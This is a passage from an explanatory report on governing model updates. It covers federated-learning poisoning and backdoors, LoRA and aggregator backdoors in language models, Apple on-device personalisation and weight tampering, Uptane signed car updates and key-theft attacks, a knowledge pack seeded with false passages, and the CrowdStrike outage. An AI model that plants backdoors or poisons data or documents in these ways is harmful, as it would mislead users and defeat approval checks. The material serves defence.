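That conclusion doesn't extend to backdoors. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that simple mislabelled data can plant one despite state-of-the-art defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight phones in 80,000, or 0.01%, which falls within the supposedly practical range, although that run had no cap. Wang and colleagues used 0.5% to 1%, which is five to ten times the practical limit for false data. The limits are expert judgement, drawn from surveys and a workshop at Google, where two of the paper's four authors worked. Nobody has published a count of hostile phones, and the experiments on both sides use public datasets because the real ones are private.

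On this evidence, a keyboard with a billion users and a size cap looks hard to poison, but the same can't be said of a small fleet. Among the 400 warehouse robots, 1% is four machines, and anyone who controls the network at one of the twelve sites might reach 33 robots. Federations of hospitals or banks are smaller still, with at most about a hundred members. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider hostile software unlikely there because the members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. These federations have too few members to dilute a bad one's updates, so their protection comes from knowing who the members are.

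### Recent work and language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 haven't settled the dispute. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences because researchers had mostly tested each defence alone, against a few attacks. Every device takes part in every round of their simulation, so it can't test the argument that a hostile phone is rarely chosen to take part. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) partly supports the sceptics. It describes the 2018 method of replacing the whole model as effective but less realistic, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade.

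The evidence is thinner for language models, where participants usually train and send only a LoRA add-on. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still called the effect of backdoors in this setting "underexplored". *ProtegoFed* (2026) deals with poisoned examples scattered across many participants' data, where one participant may have too little data to recognise them alone. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the add-on's two matrices can each pass inspection even when their product, the actual change to the model, is harmful. An approver should therefore test the combined model that users will run.

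The server can also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that a dishonest server can plant advertisements in a question-answering model without access to anyone's data. Caps on devices can't stop this, so whoever approves the model needs evidence that doesn't come from the server's operator. In the paper's experiments, a few steps of training on each participant's own clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. This remedy does not fit well with central approval because it leaves each participant with a slightly different model that no board has tested.

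### Independent sources and unseen tests

An approver can learn little from the number of contributing devices without knowing how many people control them. A thousand phones in one botnet are a single source, and so are 33 robots that one contractor maintains. The release board could ask for the largest share of devices that one party controls and multiply it by the number of rounds and the cap on update size. If the result is large compared with how far the model moved in training, that party could have determined much of what the model learned.

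The risk also depends on what a source can send. Google's 2026 design moved training off the phones, so an attacker who controls a phone can no longer send a made-up model update. The attacker can still send made-up training examples, which were enough to create some of Wang and colleagues' backdoors.

The test data should come from a source that supplied no training data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how the server screened for abnormal updates, and trained the hostile update to pass. A contributor who knows the approval test can likewise train an update to pass on the test images. For the robots, the board could collect images at a thirteenth warehouse and withhold them from the other twelve. It should include many rare scenes and report the results on them separately. Even then, the test will reveal a backdoor only if one of the scenes contains the attacker's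 trigger.

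## Apple devices: learning that changes only one user's device

One phone's update to a shared model reaches everyone who uses the model, which is why poisoning works. If what a phone learns stays on the phone, a bad example can harm only that phone's users, so there is much less reason to require a central board's approval first. The board would also need to see the evidence, which may be the owner's face, voice or contacts. Several features of Apple's devices therefore learn from their owner without anyone at Apple approving each change.

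### Face ID and the passcode

Face ID unlocks an iPhone by comparing the face in front of the camera with a stored template, a set of numbers that a neural network computed from the owner's face during setup. Apple trained the network on more than a billion images. Apple's *Facial matching security* explains that the template never leaves the device, even in a backup, and that only the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the phone's processor, can use it.

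Suppose the owner grows a beard and the phone no longer recognises him. If the match still exceeded a set threshold and he enters his passcode straight away, Face ID captures his face again and adds the result to his template, so the phone may recognise him with the beard next time. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) gave the same rule for the first iPhone with Face ID.

Proposal, approval and activation all take place inside the phone. The camera and neural network generate a proposed addition to the Face ID template, entering the passcode approves it, and the addition takes effect immediately on that device only. The passcode is useful as approval because it doesn't depend on the camera. A stranger who resembles the owner might produce a near miss but couldn't approve the addition without the passcode. Face ID discards the addition after a limited number of matches, or earlier if the owner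 stops matching against it or resets Face ID.

However, entering the passcode proves only that someone knows it. According to the 2017 guide, a random person has about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of unlocking the phone with their face, but the odds differ for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. If the owner's brother nearly matches and then enters the passcode, the phone can add his face to the template. This gives him little while he knows the passcode, since he can open the phone anyway. But if the owner later changes the passcode to keep him out, his face might keep working until the addition expires, because Apple doesn't list a new passcode among the events that discard it. The guide gives neither the matching threshold nor the number of matches, so nobody outside Apple can work out how long that would take.

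Face ID requires the passcode as independent confirmation only when it has failed to recognise the face. After a successful match, it may keep the new capture for a limited number of further matches without a passcode. Apple says Optic ID, which recognises the user's irises on the Vision Pro headset, updates its template after every successful authentication. In both cases, the matcher's own results determine which examples it learns from, so a false match can make the next one more likely.

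Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri*, from about 2018, describes how an iPhone learned to respond mainly to its owner. The owner said five phrases during setup, and the phone turned each into a list of numbers called a speaker vector. It then compared every new "Hey Siri" with the stored vectors and woke up if the average similarity was high enough. When it woke up, it also added the new vector to the stored ones, until it had 40. An impostor's voice could therefore be stored too, and in Apple's tests the best version accepted 3.2% of impostors' attempts. Early mistakes do the most damage, because an impostor accepted right after setup would supply one of six vectors, while one accepted at the end would supply one of 40. Apple asked for the five phrases first because enough early mistakes could make the phone reject its owner or respond to other people.

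### Central settings for private learning

How a phone learns depends on settings its owner never sees, such as how quickly to forget old behaviour. Apple chooses these settings for everyone, although the data that would show which ones work best stays on the phones. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple chose them.

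Phones whose owners had opted in stored a sample of their interactions. An engineer published a task with a range of settings to try. When a phone met the same conditions that Gboard required for training, such as being idle and charging, it downloaded the list of tasks and chose one at random. The phone built several personalised versions of the feature, one with the default settings and others with new ones, and tested them on its stored interactions. It sent back only the error scores. A program on Apple's server used scores from thousands of phones to narrow the range of settings, and the cycle repeated.

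The server did the learning, using error scores measured on the phones, whereas in Google's federated averaging the phones do the learning themselves. A few error scores reveal much less about a person than a change to every weight in a network.

One application ranked news articles. Its settings included a half-life, the time after which an article's score drops by half. The first run counted a tap on a headline as success, and six rounds of tuning reduced the prediction error by 86%. In a live A/B test, people then opened 1.98% more articles a day, but their time in the app did not increase by a statistically significant amount. A second run counted only articles that people kept open for a minimum time. Its prediction error fell by 23%, but daily article views rose by 1.87% and time in the app by 0.90%. An approver who saw only the prediction errors from the phones would have expected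 the first run to do far better than the second.

The other application was speech recognition. Each iPhone built a private vocabulary from sources such as contacts and search history, under the control of about 30 shared settings. Measuring errors was difficult because nobody had transcribed the recordings on the phones. Apple instead used a model that estimated, for each word, the probability that the recogniser had heard it correctly:

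estimated error rate = 100 × (1 − average confidence) + *ρ*

Here *ρ* is a fixed correction for words the recogniser missed altogether. A request with an average confidence of 0.85 would score 15 plus *ρ*. The confidence model relied on features that the private vocabulary barely affected, such as sound and word length. Otherwise, settings that added more private words could have raised the confidence score without improving the transcripts.

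On 3,654 requests that people had transcribed, the estimated error was 12.1% and the true error was 12.0%. On the phones, the estimate was 14.4% with 10,000 requests and settled at about 13% with 100,000 or more. Most of the remaining gap arose because Apple had removed recordings without speech from the transcribed set.

For the final check, people transcribed a sample of real requests. Where a word from the user's own vocabulary had changed the transcript, the error rate fell from 24.4% to 20.1%. Such cases made up about 3.9% of requests to the assistant. The baseline was a recogniser with no personal vocabulary, so the improvement reflects personalisation as a whole and can't be attributed to tuning alone. These historical results describe Apple's systems from 2021 and earlier.

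A phone could add a new contact to its vocabulary without anyone's approval. The 30 settings, however, determined how every phone learned, so changing them affected every phone. Paulik and colleagues report that teams commonly ran A/B tests before releasing such settings to everyone.

A single phone with a few dozen recordings can hardly tell whether its private vocabulary helps, since the estimate was still more than a point off with 10,000 requests. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) examined the same question for Google's keyboard in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*. They found that a significant fraction of users benefited from a personalised next-word model, and cautioned that personalisation must not make things worse for others. Averages across many phones can establish that personalisation helps most people, but the owner of a phone where it does harm may have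 to notice the problem and reset it.

### Personalisation and tampering

Careful choice of evidence doesn't help if another program can overwrite the learned file. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) looked for protection against this in Core ML, Apple's software for running machine-learning models on its devices. They collected 1,137 model files and related items from system software for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs. Eleven were marked to allow retraining on the device. These were copies of only three models, which predict how to present a user's interactions, how much bandwidth a stream will have and whether the user will engage with a widget.

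The team then poisoned two of the three models on a virtual iPhone. Changing 16 bytes in the interaction model's 208-byte weight file reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs, from grouping events together to showing the most recent, and left the eighth at 50/50. Changing 64 bytes in the widget model turned every "not engaged" prediction into "engaged". The system loaded both altered files, and the team found no check on the weights at that point. They argue that if a platform lets software retrain models but doesn't check signatures, personalisation is "at the file level indistinguishable from tampering."

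The experiment required an attacker with unusual access to the device. Apple stores these models on a sealed system volume, which is read-only in normal use and which the device verifies when it starts. The team had jailbroken the virtual iPhone, removing Apple's restrictions, so they could make the volume writable. On an ordinary phone, even an attacker with full administrator rights could read the files but not change them. Restarting the virtual phone restored the original predictions, although the paper argues that an attacker who controls the start-up process could make the changes last.

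The team also loaded the altered models themselves and never saw a phone feature act on a poisoned prediction. They didn't intercept a real personalisation update, and Core ML's retraining doesn't write to the copies they altered. Their evidence shows only that they found no second check on the weights behind the seal.

Agyemang and colleagues didn't report that finding to Apple because exploiting it requires administrator rights, so Apple hasn't responded to it. They sent Apple three other reports, about a crash and two leaks of internal information. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because the issues didn't cross a security boundary, and the team agrees.

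They propose checking each file's hash when the system loads it and signing the updatable models. A hash fixed at release would work for a model that never changes, but a personalised model is supposed to differ from the released one. Apple also can't sign weights that a phone hasn't learned yet, so the phone would have to sign them itself, with a key that only its training software could use. These signatures would distinguish training from tampering, but a model trained on bad examples would still receive a valid one.

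### A frozen network with a small adjustable layer

A designer can avoid the need to sign new weights by never changing them. Xu (2026), in *MeloTune*, describes an iPhone app that chooses music to suit the listener's mood. A model trained in advance estimates how stimulating each track is, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a network with 94,552 weights uses such estimates to predict the listener's mood. That network stays frozen after release. The app learns only a correction to the estimates:

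corrected value = released estimate + *c* × *δ*

The app keeps a separate adjustment *δ*, limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, for each genre and time of day. When the listener skips a track, finishes it or changes the volume, the app sets *δ* to 85% of its old value plus 15% of the latest signal. The confidence *c* starts at zero and grows by 0.05 with each observation until it reaches 1.

In Xu's example, 22 observations of afternoon pop produced an adjustment of −0.179 at full confidence, so a song with an estimate of 0.40 counted as 0.22. A single observation of afternoon electronic music produced an adjustment of −0.142, but at a confidence of 0.05 it lowered the estimate by only 0.007.

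This makes approval easier because a tester can run MeloTune with corrections across the whole range from −0.5 to 0.5 before release, whereas nobody can test in advance what a network will do after retraining on each user's data. Deleting the corrections restores the original behaviour exactly. The limit is loose, though, since 0.5 is a quarter of the scale and could make a calm track count as lively.

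There is little evidence so far that the corrections make the music suit the listener better. The published figures come from 46 observations of one listener on one day, and they show only that the mechanism runs. The frozen network needs closer scrutiny than the corrections because every user receives it and it was trained on just 204 sessions of Xu's own listening.

MeloTune's learned adjustments stay on one phone, but they can also affect other people's devices. Phones in a shared listening session send each other estimates of their listeners' moods, and these estimates include the personal corrections. In a test with two devices, each kept changing its music in response to the other. Xu stopped this loop by making a device wait 60 seconds before it treats music prompted by a peer as evidence of its own listener's mood. Because phones can affect each other in this way, tests on single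 phones aren't enough to approve this feature.

### When the released model changes

Local state depends on the released model that was running when the device learned it. The speaker vectors in a "Hey Siri" profile, for example, are the output of a particular network, and a new network would produce different vectors for the same voice. Apple therefore stored the "Hey Siri" recordings on the phone alongside the vectors. After an update, the phone could run the old recordings through the new network and rebuild the profile without the owner having to repeat anything.

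This repair requires keeping the recordings. Face ID discards its images as soon as it has computed the numbers, which is better for privacy but means that a new face network could not recompute them from the same images. The new network would have to work with the old numbers, or the owner would have to enrol again.

App developers have met the same problem with LoRA adapters, which go to all users of an app and so aren't local state. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) introduced a way for developers to train these adapters for the language model on Apple's devices. Training finds an add-on *BA* that works with the weights *W*. If Apple replaces *W* with *W*′, then *W*′ + *BA* is a model that nobody has trained or tested. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* therefore told developers to train a separate adapter, of about 160 MB, for each version of the system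 model. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked for the tools for version 27 of the operating systems and learned that Apple no longer supported adapters from that version on.

A developer knows that an old adapter needs replacing, but a small numerical correction can carry over to a new model without any warning. Suppose an update to MeloTune improves its estimates and lowers the pop song's base score for everyone from 0.40 to 0.22. The listener's stored adjustment still subtracts 0.18, so the song counts as 0.04. The update has made this listener's results worse, and even if every later signal is neutral, it takes about four more observations to halve the error.

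Tests on newly set-up phones would miss this fault because those phones have no adjustments yet. Apple's federated evaluation suggests a better test: before the release, phones that already have local state run the candidate on their stored interactions and report the error scores. A phone that rolls back to the old model may also keep adjustments it learned under the new one. To prevent that, the phone can label its local state with the model version it belongs to and keep the previous copy until the new release has proved reliable.

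## Uptane: signed installation of updates in cars

A personal correction to a phone's model mostly affects the phone's owner, but a faulty braking model in a car can injure people who never agreed to use it. A car should install an update only if the right people have approved it. The car has to check that approval itself, because somebody may have tampered with the mobile network or USB stick that delivers the update.

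The Uptane standard describes how road vehicles can install signed software updates. A mainstream car can contain up to 100 million lines of code, spread over many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which control parts such as the brakes and door locks. Several suppliers write this software, and different cars need different combinations of it. Uptane builds on The Update Framework (TUF), a general design for secure software updates from 2009.

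### Signatures, and why one key isn't enough

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash, or fingerprint. The publisher then uses a secret number, the private key, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that somebody used the private key to sign exactly this file. The check doesn't show who used the key, so signatures made with a stolen key also pass.

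In 2010, most update systems trusted a single key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the danger with a break-in from August 2008, when an intruder got into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed it on that same server. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might also have had.

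Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux publisher, signed several malicious versions of a widely used program. Red Hat believes the signing key never left its special hardware, but the malicious packages still had valid signatures, and Red Hat had no secure way to withdraw them. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key.

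An attacker can do harm without a malicious file, for example by hiding a security fix or combining versions that don't work together. A device therefore needs to check that each file is genuine, is current and belongs with the other files it is installing.

### The four roles of The Update Framework

TUF divides signing among four roles with separate keys. Each role signs small metadata files, which a device checks before using the software.

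The targets role signs the list of approved files, with the size and hash of each. It can delegate part of this work, so a carmaker might let its brake supplier sign brake software and nothing else. The snapshot role signs the current version numbers of all these lists, so a device can tell which lists belong together. The timestamp role signs a short, frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the latest. The root role signs the list of keys that devices should trust for every role, including its own. Devices leave the factory with the root's public keys installed.

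An attacker who steals only the timestamp key can't install anything, but can keep presenting an old snapshot as the latest one until that snapshot expires. This is called a freeze attack, and it hides new updates from devices.

A stolen snapshot key is useless by itself, because devices accept only a snapshot whose hash the timestamp role has signed. A thief with both the snapshot and timestamp keys can show a device a combination of target lists that never existed at the same time. In a car, this could pair new brake software with old, incompatible stability software. The thief can also announce very high version numbers, so that devices later reject genuine lists as outdated.

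A thief with the targets key can approve malicious software. The new target list must still appear in a signed snapshot and timestamp, so the thief also needs the snapshot and timestamp keys, or access to a server that automatically signs a snapshot of any upload. *PEP 458*, a proposal to protect Python packages with TUF, likewise expects attackers to need several separately stored keys. A stolen supplier key is dangerous in the same way, but only for the files that the supplier may sign.

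Theft of the root keys is the worst case, because the thief can assign new keys to every other role and devices will trust them. The specification advises assuming that the attackers have taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

TUF limits the damage an attacker can do with the keys that are most exposed. The timestamp key has to be on a connected server, where attackers can reach it, but stealing it does little damage. The root keys can stay in a safe because the publisher rarely needs them.

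### Thresholds, key replacement and expiry

A role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures. Suppose three managers each hold a root key, and devices require signatures from two of them. Devices will reject anything signed by a thief with only one key, and if one manager loses their key, the other two can still sign.

If each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief obtains at least two of the three is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. With only one key, the risk would be 5%. The improvement disappears if all three keys are in the same safe, or if the managers sign whatever a colleague sends them.

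Uptane's deployment guidance suggests requiring five of eight keys for the root role and three of four for approving software. It recommends a single key for roles that a server performs automatically, because attackers who take over the server can use every key on it.

A threshold also allows managers to replace a stolen key. The two managers who still have their keys sign a new root list that replaces the stolen key with a new one. A device accepts this list if enough keys from the old set and enough from the new set have signed it, and if its version number is one higher than the previous list's. A car that has spent two years in a garage downloads every root list it missed and checks each against the one before. Fedora couldn't replace its key this way in 2008 because its users trusted only that key.

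Every metadata file also has an expiry date, which limits how long an attacker can pass off an old file as current. Uptane suggests about a day for files that a server signs automatically and about a year for root lists. When a list expires, the car can still drive with its existing software, but it won't install anything from that list and reports a possible freeze attack.

This requires the car to know the time. An attacker can make an old list look current by setting the car's clock back, or block all updates by setting it so far forward that every list looks expired. Uptane advises against using GPS as the clock because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals.

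### Two repositories

Carmakers want to send different updates to different cars at short notice. A person can't take a signing key out of a safe each time one of a million cars requests instructions, so a server has to sign them automatically. But anyone who breaks into that server can also sign instructions. According to a presentation by Uptane (2017), carmakers using earlier systems had to choose between tailoring updates to each vehicle and keeping updates secure after a break-in.

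Uptane avoids this choice with two repositories, each with its own set of the four roles. The image repository holds the software files, which Uptane calls images, and signed lists of the approved images, which are the same for every car. People manage this repository with offline keys and update it perhaps every two weeks or every month.

The director repository selects which approved images a particular car should install. It runs automatically and keeps a database of the ECUs in every car. When a car reports what it has installed, the director works out which images the car should have next and which of them depend on or conflict with each other. It then signs instructions specific to that car. The director's keys are online, except those of its root role.

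The image repository therefore controls approval, and the director controls activation. Uptane separates the two more clearly than most designs do, because each has its own keys and the car checks both signatures. A proposal can come from any source, such as a supplier's engineers or a model trained on road data, but it has no effect until someone with offline keys signs the resulting image.

### One update, check by check

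Suppose a carmaker has approved version 8 of a model that detects pedestrians in the front camera's images, and the director selects it for a particular car. One ECU in the car, called the primary, downloads updates for the others. It makes these checks in order:

1. It obtains the current time from a secure source.
2. It checks the director's root list, which shows which director keys it should trust.
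3. It checks the director's timestamp and snapshot. If the snapshot hasn't changed, there is nothing new and the process ends.
4. It checks the director's target list, which gives the serial number of the camera unit and the name, size and hash of the version 8 file. No ECU may appear twice, and every ECU on the list must actually be in this car.
5. It checks the image repository's root list, timestamp, snapshot and target lists in the same way, following any delegation to the camera's supplier.
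6. It compares the two repositories. Both must list a file with the same name, size and hash. If the carmaker uses hardware types and release counters (numbers that rise with new releases), these must match too, and the counter can't be lower than before.
7. It downloads the file and checks that its size and hash match the lists.

The camera unit then makes its own checks and installs the file when conditions are suitable. The carmaker can require, for example, that the car is parked and that the unit has a backup of its current software. After installation, the unit signs a report of the version it is running, and the primary passes the report to the director. If a check fails, the unit keeps its old software and reports the failure.

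Suppose an attacker steals the director's online keys and tells the car to install an altered detector that ignores cyclists. The first five checks succeed, because the director's signatures are valid and the image repository is unchanged. The sixth check fails, because no approved list contains the altered file's hash, and the attacker can't add it without the offline keys. If the attacker instead lists the hash of the genuine version 8 but sends the altered file, the seventh check fails.

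### What stolen keys can still do

An attacker who controls the director can still misuse approved software by withholding updates or choosing versions that don't work together. These attacks require only the power to activate software, so a carmaker still has to guard the director well. The comparison of hardware types prevents the attacker from installing software meant for another kind of ECU.

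Uptane's testing procedure gives attackers another opportunity. Under its guidance, carmakers add a new image to the image repository before trying it on reserved test vehicles. During the test, the image already has a valid approval signature, and only the director keeps it out of customers' cars. Someone who stole the director's keys could send the image to those cars until the carmaker removed it from the approved list, even if it had failed the test. Faults in learned models often appear only on the road, so it would be safer to sign test versions with keys that only the test vehicles trust.

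Some ECUs are also too slow or have too little memory to make all the checks. Uptane lets them check only the director's target list. Normally the primary has already done the full comparison for them. But an attacker who has the director's key and can send messages on the car's internal network can install malicious software on these ECUs. They also can't replace their trusted keys over the air, so the guidance recommends a visit to a dealer if the director's key is stolen.

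Stealing the image repository's keys is more serious. A car that performs full verification will not install a malicious image until the director selects it, but the director is automated and may well select any new image that appears to suit the car. The guidance recommends restoring the image repository from an offline backup and then updating every vehicle by hand.

Having two repositories also doesn't guarantee that two independent groups control them. Uptane advises using a different key for each role, but the same five administrators could hold enough root keys for both repositories. The software that manages the signing can also be a weak point. The security company X41 (2025) audited a server for TUF metadata and warned that flaws in the server or its setup could let an attacker distribute malicious software.

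### Returning to an older version

If version 8 of the pedestrian detector makes cars brake for shadows, the carmaker may want to go back to version 7. Unless the carmaker takes further steps, the cars may reject the older version, because an order to install it looks like a rollback attack. In a rollback attack, someone offers a device an old version with a valid signature to exploit a fault that later versions fixed.

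Uptane prevents attackers from reinstalling old images in two ways. A car rejects any metadata file with a lower version number than the last one it accepted, so an attacker can't replay an old list. It also rejects any image with a lower release counter than the previous image, because an attacker who has the director's keys can sign a new list that selects an old image.

The carmaker can still restore the old weights by approving them again. If version 7 had release counter 12 and version 8 has 13, the key holders can sign the unchanged version 7 file with counter 14. The cars will install it because 14 is higher than 13. The director can't do this alone, because the counter in its list must match the one in the image repository.

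The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes the same method for small connected devices. RFC 9019 (2021) sets out the update architecture, and RFC 9124 (2022) lists what the signed description of an update, called a manifest, should contain. Every manifest needs a sequence number, and a device must reject any manifest with a lower number than its current one. Because this number is separate from the software's version number, a publisher can return devices to an old version by issuing a new manifest for it with a higher sequence number, which RFC 9124 explicitly allows.

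Approving the old version again takes time because people have to fetch their offline keys, and cars continue to brake for shadows in the meantime. A carmaker could avoid the delay by never raising the release counter, so that the director could switch between versions immediately. Uptane advises against this because a thief with the director's keys could also choose any old version still on the approved list.

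The standard describes the counter as rising with every release. The deployment guidance is more flexible and recommends raising it whenever returning to earlier versions would be dangerous. Under that rule, the person who sets the counter also decides who may undo the release. If versions 7 and 8 have the same counter, the director can return to version 7 on its own, but if version 8 has a higher counter, somebody has to approve version 7 again.

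For a model, this requires knowing what the new version fixed. If version 7 failed to notice people in high-visibility vests and version 8 notices them, the carmaker should raise the counter. Returning to version 7 would end the false braking but make the car blind to vests again. It might be better to switch off automatic braking until version 9 is ready, although that carries risks of its own. (A unit that can't start after a failed installation needs its backup copy, because it can't carry out any of these steps.)

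### Signing models

Uptane treats a model's weights like any other file, and a learned model needs the same checks as other software. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports a test of signed updates on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The Pi ran a language model that answered questions from a "knowledge pack", a set of documents with a search index. A new pack changes the system's answers without changing the model's weights.

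They tried nine attacks. A program that checked only signatures and hashes stopped three of them: a pack from an unknown signer, one with an altered document and one with an index from a different build. It accepted an older pack, a reissued copy of the current one, an expired one, one built for an incompatible search model and two signed with a revoked key. Adding checks on the sequence number, expiry date, revocation and compatibility stopped all nine attacks and raised the median time from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds.

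At first, the stricter program accepted a signature from any known key but checked only the key named in the manifest for revocation. An attacker could therefore sign with a revoked key, name the current key in the manifest, and pass the check. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found and corrected this flaw before repeating the tests. They also assumed that an attacker can't reset the device's stored sequence number, which would make rollback attacks possible again.

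In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its software for signing AI models. The software hashes every file in a model, including the weights and configuration, and signs the list of hashes. A user can then check that nobody has altered the model since its publisher signed it. The signature doesn't show whether the model is the latest version, so a device also needs a sequence number and an expiry date.

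NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, but it is unclear how many devices in 2026 check such signatures before loading a model, and an unchecked signature gives no protection. The researchers who examined Apple's updatable models found no signature check when Core ML loaded them. For systems that answer from documents, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no standard that combines document origin with sequence numbers, expiry and revocation.

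The meaning of a signature also depends on what it covers. Uptane's signatures cover the hash of each file, so every new version needs a new signature. In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) instead propose giving each robot an identity hash that covers the names of its skills, such as "grasp" and "place", but not their versions. An upgrade from grasp 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 leaves the hash unchanged, as it did in 100 simulated trials. They argue that a robot would otherwise need a new certificate for every trial of a new version, which would be prohibitive in regulated fields.

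In this design, new versions still have to pass validation and shadow tests, but the robot's certificate no longer shows which weights the robot is running. The certificate would stay the same even if an upgraded grasping skill squeezed harder. A design like this needs a separate signed record of the exact versions in use.

### Approving the wrong thing

Even a signature on the exact file does not show how well a model behaves. In another test, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added 150 false passages to a knowledge pack and signed it with the publisher's current key. The pack passed every check, as they expected. They then asked the model 30 questions it had previously answered correctly. It got none right, giving the planted answer to 14, declining to answer 15 and giving some other answer to one. Further checks on whether the documents supported the answers caught only one of the 14, because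 the false passages supported the planted answers.

This test was small and targeted particular questions, and both authors work for a company that develops software in this area. But the underlying point doesn't depend on the numbers. A critic in the online discussion of *PEP 458* similarly objected that TUF would do nothing about malicious packages published legitimately. Uptane's standard also excludes malware inside a trusted package from its scope. If a release board approves and signs a model with a backdoor, the signature shows only that the model hasn't been altered since it was signed, so cars will still install it.

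After such a mistake, a signature still helps investigators find the affected cars and the people who made the decision, because it identifies the exact file and the keys used to approve it. To judge whether the decision was right, investigators also need the test results and the reasons for the approval, which a hash of the weights does not contain.

UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to keep records of this kind. It took effect in January 2021 and applies in places including the European Union and Japan. It doesn't prescribe Uptane or any other technology. A carmaker must first show a government-appointed approval authority that it has a sound system for managing updates, and the resulting certificate is valid for at most three years.

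For each update, the carmaker must identify which cars should receive it and confirm that it is compatible with their configuration. It must also assess whether the update affects anything the authority examined when it approved that type of car. If so, the carmaker must go back to the authority, which can extend the existing approval or require new tests. Otherwise, the carmaker can release the update without the authority's involvement.

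The regulation also requires the car to protect updates against tampering and to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. The carmaker must inform the driver before the update and, if installing it while driving could be unsafe, ensure that nobody can drive the car during the installation.

Inspectors can identify the approved software by a number that the carmaker assigns to each regulated function. The number has to change when a software update leads to a new or extended approval. It may be hard to tell whether a retrained model needs such an approval. A retrained pedestrian detector adds no function and may have the same size and structure as the old one, but it can still change when the car brakes. The carmaker has to measure that difference before deciding whether to involve the authority.

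## CrowdStrike's July 2024 failure: why updates are released in stages

A car that follows Uptane's rules rejects a forged update, but it installs a genuine one that contains a mistake. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a genuine file containing a mistake that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. According to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024), Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike released its program code in stages but sent this file to all customers at once because it regarded the file as data.

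### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer to detect attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Because attackers keep changing their methods, CrowdStrike sends the sensors new detection rules up to 10 or 12 times a day. Each rule fills in every field of a template in the sensor's code with either a pattern to look for or a wildcard, which matches anything.

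In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism that lets programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the test rules and the first released rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The template passed a stress test on 5 March, and the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April worked as intended.

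On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. An automated validator had checked them first, but it was also written as if the sensor supplied 21 values, so it passed both. When a sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the file affected only Windows computers that ran sensor version 7.11 or later, were online during that time, and received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

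According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), the sensor accepts files only over a verified connection to CrowdStrike's servers and compares each file with its hash. The faulty file passed these checks because it was the file CrowdStrike meant to send, and it would also have passed a signature check like Uptane's.

### Code went out in stages, but content did not

CrowdStrike tested new sensor code, ran it on its own computers, gave it to early adopters and only then offered it to everyone. Customers could run the latest version on some machines and stay one or two versions behind on others. The sensor's machine-learning models went through the same process because CrowdStrike ships them with the code.

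The detection rules, which CrowdStrike calls content, skipped those stages. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a congressional hearing that before July the company hadn't used phased deployment for content or put it through the same quality checks as code, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). A hospital that stayed two versions behind to avoid new faults still received new rules as soon as CrowdStrike published them. If its version was 7.11 or later, its computers could still crash. Customers decided when to activate new code, but CrowdStrike both approved and activated new content.

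CrowdStrike's root cause analysis describes this content as "not code or a kernel driver." The file contained no program instructions, but code in the kernel acted on its contents. That code had gone through a staged release months earlier, and the fault had not appeared. An operator therefore has to test and stage each new data file together with the code that will read it.

Model weights, confidence thresholds and prompts are also data that a program reads. An organisation may require a board's approval for new weights but let any engineer edit the settings file that contains the threshold. In the warehouse, that engineer could change every robot's behaviour within seconds, without a test or a ten-robot trial.

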